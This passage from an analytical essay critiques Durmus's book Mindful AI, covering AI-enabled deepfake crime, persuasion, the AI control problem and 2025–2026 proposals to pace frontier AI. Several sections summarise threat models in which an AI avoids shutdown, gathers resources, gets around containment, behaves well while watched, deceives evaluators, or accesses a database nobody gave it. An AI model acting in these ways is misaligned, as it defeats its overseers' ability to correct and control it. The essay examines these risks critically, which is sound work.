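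Durmus's own language doesn't always make AI clearer. Just before he claims to have "demystified" AI, he tells readers to be mindful with it, because otherwise "it will overtake you one day". He may only mean that machines will become better than careless people at their jobs, but the phrase also suggests a rival gaining on us, which is a mystifying way to describe software. Calling AI a "partner" has a similar problem, since a partner normally shares one's aims and bears some of the loss. A chatbot whose maker profits when people keep using it might be better compared to an adviser who earns a commission.

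### Crime and persuasion

The longest article in *Mindful AI*, at 17 pages, is "The Criminal Potential of Artificial Intelligence". Durmus probably based it on a workshop that University College London's Dawes Centre for Future Crime held in February 2019. The workshop covered the same subject, and the organisers used "Criminal potential" as a heading in their account of it.

The 31 participants came from universities, business and government. Working in small groups, they ranked possible crimes by the harm to victims, the gain to the criminal, how feasible the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video of real people came first in the final ranking of 18 types of crime, and forged art and music came last. "Snake oil", the sale of worthless services as AI, ranked in the middle. It works only on customers who believe that AI can do almost anything, so demystifying AI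 would be a defence against it.

The ranking recorded the participants' opinions, but their main fear has proved well founded. *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* lists extortion, fraud, sexual offences and defamation among the crimes that deepfakes now make easier. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites research in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos, and overestimated their ability to do so. Someone who gets a call that sounds like their daughter in trouble is therefore safer hanging up and ringing her usual number than trying to judge the voice by ear.

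The workshop's participants thought that changes in public behaviour might be the only effective defence against impersonation, but the organisers noted that a general distrust of visual evidence would also harm society. For example, a court that distrusts all video evidence will sometimes let a guilty person go.

AI can also influence people without faking anything. Psychiatric Times calls AI systems "uniquely persuasive cognitive partners" and notes that they simulate understanding and adapt to the user. But persuasion is not always manipulation, because people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. There is nothing wrong with a chatbot talking a saver out of a bad pension plan by explaining the fees. To tell whether a chatbot has improved someone's judgment or bypassed it, we would have to check whether what it said was true and whether it left out anything important.

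## How does Durmus see the control of advanced AI, and where does that place him in the safety debate?

Durmus thinks people should keep AI from becoming fully involved in their lives until someone has solved the AI control problem, which is how to keep very capable AI systems under human direction. The problem concerns systems that their owners might not be able to switch off, unlike a biased lending model, which a bank can switch off once somebody notices the bias.

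Durmus gives the control of advanced AI one page of *Mindful AI*, where he writes that the problem "is still underestimated and receives too little attention". He says we should let AI "interfere fully in our lives" only when we have found "a satisfactory solution", and that there is still a long way to go.

This is a conditional rule that there should be no full interference without a satisfactory solution. It permits partial use in the meantime, which is consistent with Durmus's work building predictive models. It also doesn't oblige anyone to allow full interference once the problem is solved, since there could be other reasons to refuse, such as privacy.

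### The problem he wants solved

Worry about controlling advanced AI is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 script for the BBC, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Uncontrollable AI as an existential risk*, Alan Turing asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* reproduces the passage in which he called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

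The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the worry into a research problem in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a system can be very intelligent and still have almost any goal. Most goals would give it a reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, because both would help it achieve the goal. People could try to limit what the system can do, for example by keeping it off the internet, but a system much cleverer than they are might get around the limits. They could also try to give it good goals, but tests might not show whether they had succeeded, because a system with bad goals has a reason to behave well while people can still stop it.

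The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the danger with gorillas, which are stronger than people but live at our mercy because we are more intelligent. He traces the problem to giving machines fixed objectives, which never include everything we care about. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, Wolchover (2020) compares such a machine to a genie that might cut off the heating in January when someone asks it to "make my home eco-friendly".

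Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of doing its owner 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it lets the owner decide, and the owner stops only harmful plans, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by letting the owner switch it off. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues analysed this reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). The benefit disappears if the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, and deferring can be the worse choice if the owner often misjudges plans.

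Durmus offers no such technical proposal with his rule. The glossary of *Mindful AI* has a one-page entry on the control problem and others on superintelligence and the technological singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow. He also includes a two-page article, "What is Singularity?". These headings suggest that he means the problem Bostrom and Russell describe, not just routine software management. His 2023 *Brief Guide of 12 Strategies* promises practical tips for individuals, which may help people manage their apps but wouldn't restrain the kind of machine Good described.

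### What counts as a solution, and who has to wait?

Durmus doesn't define "satisfactory". Yampolskiy (2022), a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. If Yampolskiy is right and Durmus requires full control, Durmus's rule is a permanent ban. But "a long way to go" sounds as if Durmus expects us to get there.

A weaker standard would be enough for many uses. We let aeroplanes fly without proof that they will never crash, partly because we can learn from a crash and repair the rest of the fleet. That works for AI only if people can recover from its failures. The standard should therefore be higher when a failure would be harder to undo, and highest for a system that could stop people from correcting it.

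"Fully" is just as unclear. An AI system that runs a country's power grid with no manual override interferes fully in people's lives and a spam filter doesn't, but most uses fall somewhere between. Organisations also tend to adopt AI gradually. A hospital might let it sort scans, then draft reports, then send them out without a doctor's signature, and no single step would look like full interference. One possible test is whether people could take the job back. If doctors lose skills when they work with AI, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they might, a hospital could fail that test without changing its software.

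The rule also leaves unclear who "we" are. A patient can't decide how a hospital uses AI, and a hospital can't decide for its competitors. If European governments waited while American and Chinese companies went ahead, Europeans would lose some of the benefits of AI and still face much of the danger. The rule therefore needs an international agreement, or some other way to make others wait. Durmus calls for regulation elsewhere, but he mentions neither here.

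Another gap in the rule is that it restricts how people use AI but not what companies build. The blog post *AIs and alignment with human values* describes an argument by Jessica Dai, a co-founder of Reboot, that fears about artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that we choose to hand our decisions to AI and give it direct access to things like the power grid. Durmus's rule forbids that choice, but this is enough only if systems have no access beyond what people give them. The agent in the earlier example, which breaks into a health database, takes access nobody gave it. A company could also train Good's machine in a closed laboratory without breaking the rule, so if the danger begins there, the rule would not prevent it.

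### A tsunami nobody chose

The rule assumes that people can say no to AI. Durmus's tsunami image, nine pages earlier, suggests that they can't, because nobody can refuse a tsunami or be blamed for one. He had already used the line in *The AI Thought Book*, so it wasn't a slip. The image conveys urgency well, and better than the wave in the title of *The Coming Wave*, a later book by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. According to Daily Sabah, Suleyman also draws on Russell's gorillas in that book.

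Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to this way of thinking. She told a Carnegie Council podcast that people treat AI like the weather, as if they could decide whether to take an umbrella but not whether it rains. She calls this "completely wrong and false" because people build AI and so have options, "starting with the option of not building it". In most cases, she says, a very small group makes the choice. By her reasoning, Durmus's advice to be mindful only helps people adapt to AI and doesn't address whether it should be built.

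The tsunami is a poor image for a writer who wants people to answer for what AI does, because it leaves out the people who could have acted differently. It describes fairly well the experience of a translator whose agency replaces her with software. She may well feel that AI has hit her like a flood, and being mindful would not have saved her job. But somebody at the agency decided to buy the software, and somebody else decided to build and sell it.

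Durmus does mention some of those people elsewhere. He writes that a few "Big-Techs" dominate AI, which is increasingly becoming a "power instrument". He doesn't name the companies or say over whom they have power, and his stated worry is that their dominance could have "adverse effects on AI", rather than on people. The remark comes in a list of the field's shortcomings, alongside wasted energy and a shortage of usable data, whereas critics of corporate power more often complain that these companies collect too much data. His concern may therefore be partly that a few large companies could squeeze out smaller firms and other approaches to AI.

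Dignum shares the concern about power but thinks it is a mistake to treat AI as the property of Big Tech, because universities and non-profit organisations make significant contributions too. If she is right, people could also change the companies' dominance.

### Present harms or loss of control?

Some people who worry about AI think present harms and corporate power should be addressed first, while others disagree. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, say they take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions about superintelligence undermine effective governance. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that more urgent harms should come first, especially because researchers have limited resources. It also cites evidence that AI progress had slowed. Events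 in 2026 have made that evidence out of date, but the argument about limited resources doesn't depend on it.

The hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs illustrates the case for this priority. It harmed real people, and researchers could measure the harm and knew how to reduce it. Money spent on controlling a hypothetical superintelligence would not have helped those patients.

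James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, adds a political reason in Noema's *The politics of superintelligence* (2025). Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his remark that the "loudest prophets of superintelligence" are the people building the systems they warn about. He argues that once we accept AGI as inevitable, we stop asking whether anyone should build it and let a small group of technologists decide our future. This is a good reason to be suspicious of the companies, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false, since Turing and Good gave similar warnings with no AI products to sell.

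Other researchers put loss of control first because it might be impossible to repair. Obermeyer's team could correct the hospital algorithm after years of use, but nobody could correct a system that was able to resist, so the work has to be done before an accident. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls on governments to halt development. It cites a warning in a report for the US State Department that loss of control "could pose an extinction-level threat to the human species". Arguments from such high stakes can seem to justify almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the disaster, so people who demand a halt also need to show that the risk is substantial.

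The two camps compete for money and researchers, but perhaps less for public concern. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms such as bias (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The experiments did not test whether a government that funds research on control will spend less on enforcing equality law.

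Durmus doesn't choose between the camps, which disagree about which danger should have priority for research money. He never says which should. Judged by space, he is closer to the critics of present harms, since the chapter on AI ethics in *Mindful AI* takes up about 20 pages and the passage on control takes up one. But his rule on control is stricter than anything he asks for on bias. He wants ethical guidelines for biased algorithms, and doesn't ask banks to stop using such algorithms until the bias problem is solved.

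### Would the proposals of 2026 meet his condition?

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The letter covers what happens inside the laboratories and what to do about competitors who won't wait, both of which Durmus's rule leaves out. It is also less demanding than his rule, because the signatories asked for the ability to slow down, not a promise to stop until the control problem is solved.

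Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed proposal that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let governments block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

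Durmus's waiting period would last until a solution was found, unlike Amodei's, which would end on a set date. Ninety days may be enough for evaluators to discover that a model deceives them, but not to learn how to prevent it. Much would then depend on whether the government used its power to block the next training run. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. O'Sullivan's suspicion of the industry supports this criticism, though a rule can help a large company and still make the public safer.

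The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They favour familiar safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. On this view, there is no single control problem to solve before AI enters our lives, and a hospital and a power company would each need their own precautions. Rapid progress in laboratories doesn't by itself refute their forecast, which is largely about how slowly organisations change. Their argument would be much weaker if a system could do great damage before any organisation had adopted it.

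Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with several of their opponents, who expect superhuman AI much sooner. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knew how to align AI with human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems. The second point is close to a workable version of Durmus's rule, with "critical systems" in place of "fully".

Durmus does not appear to have commented publicly on any of these proposals, and the publisher's description of his 2026 novel, *The Library of the Dead*, doesn't mention the control of AI. He could support the letter or Amodei's plan as a first step without contradicting his 2022 rule, but neither would meet his condition, because both would let AI spread further into daily life before anyone had solved the control problem.
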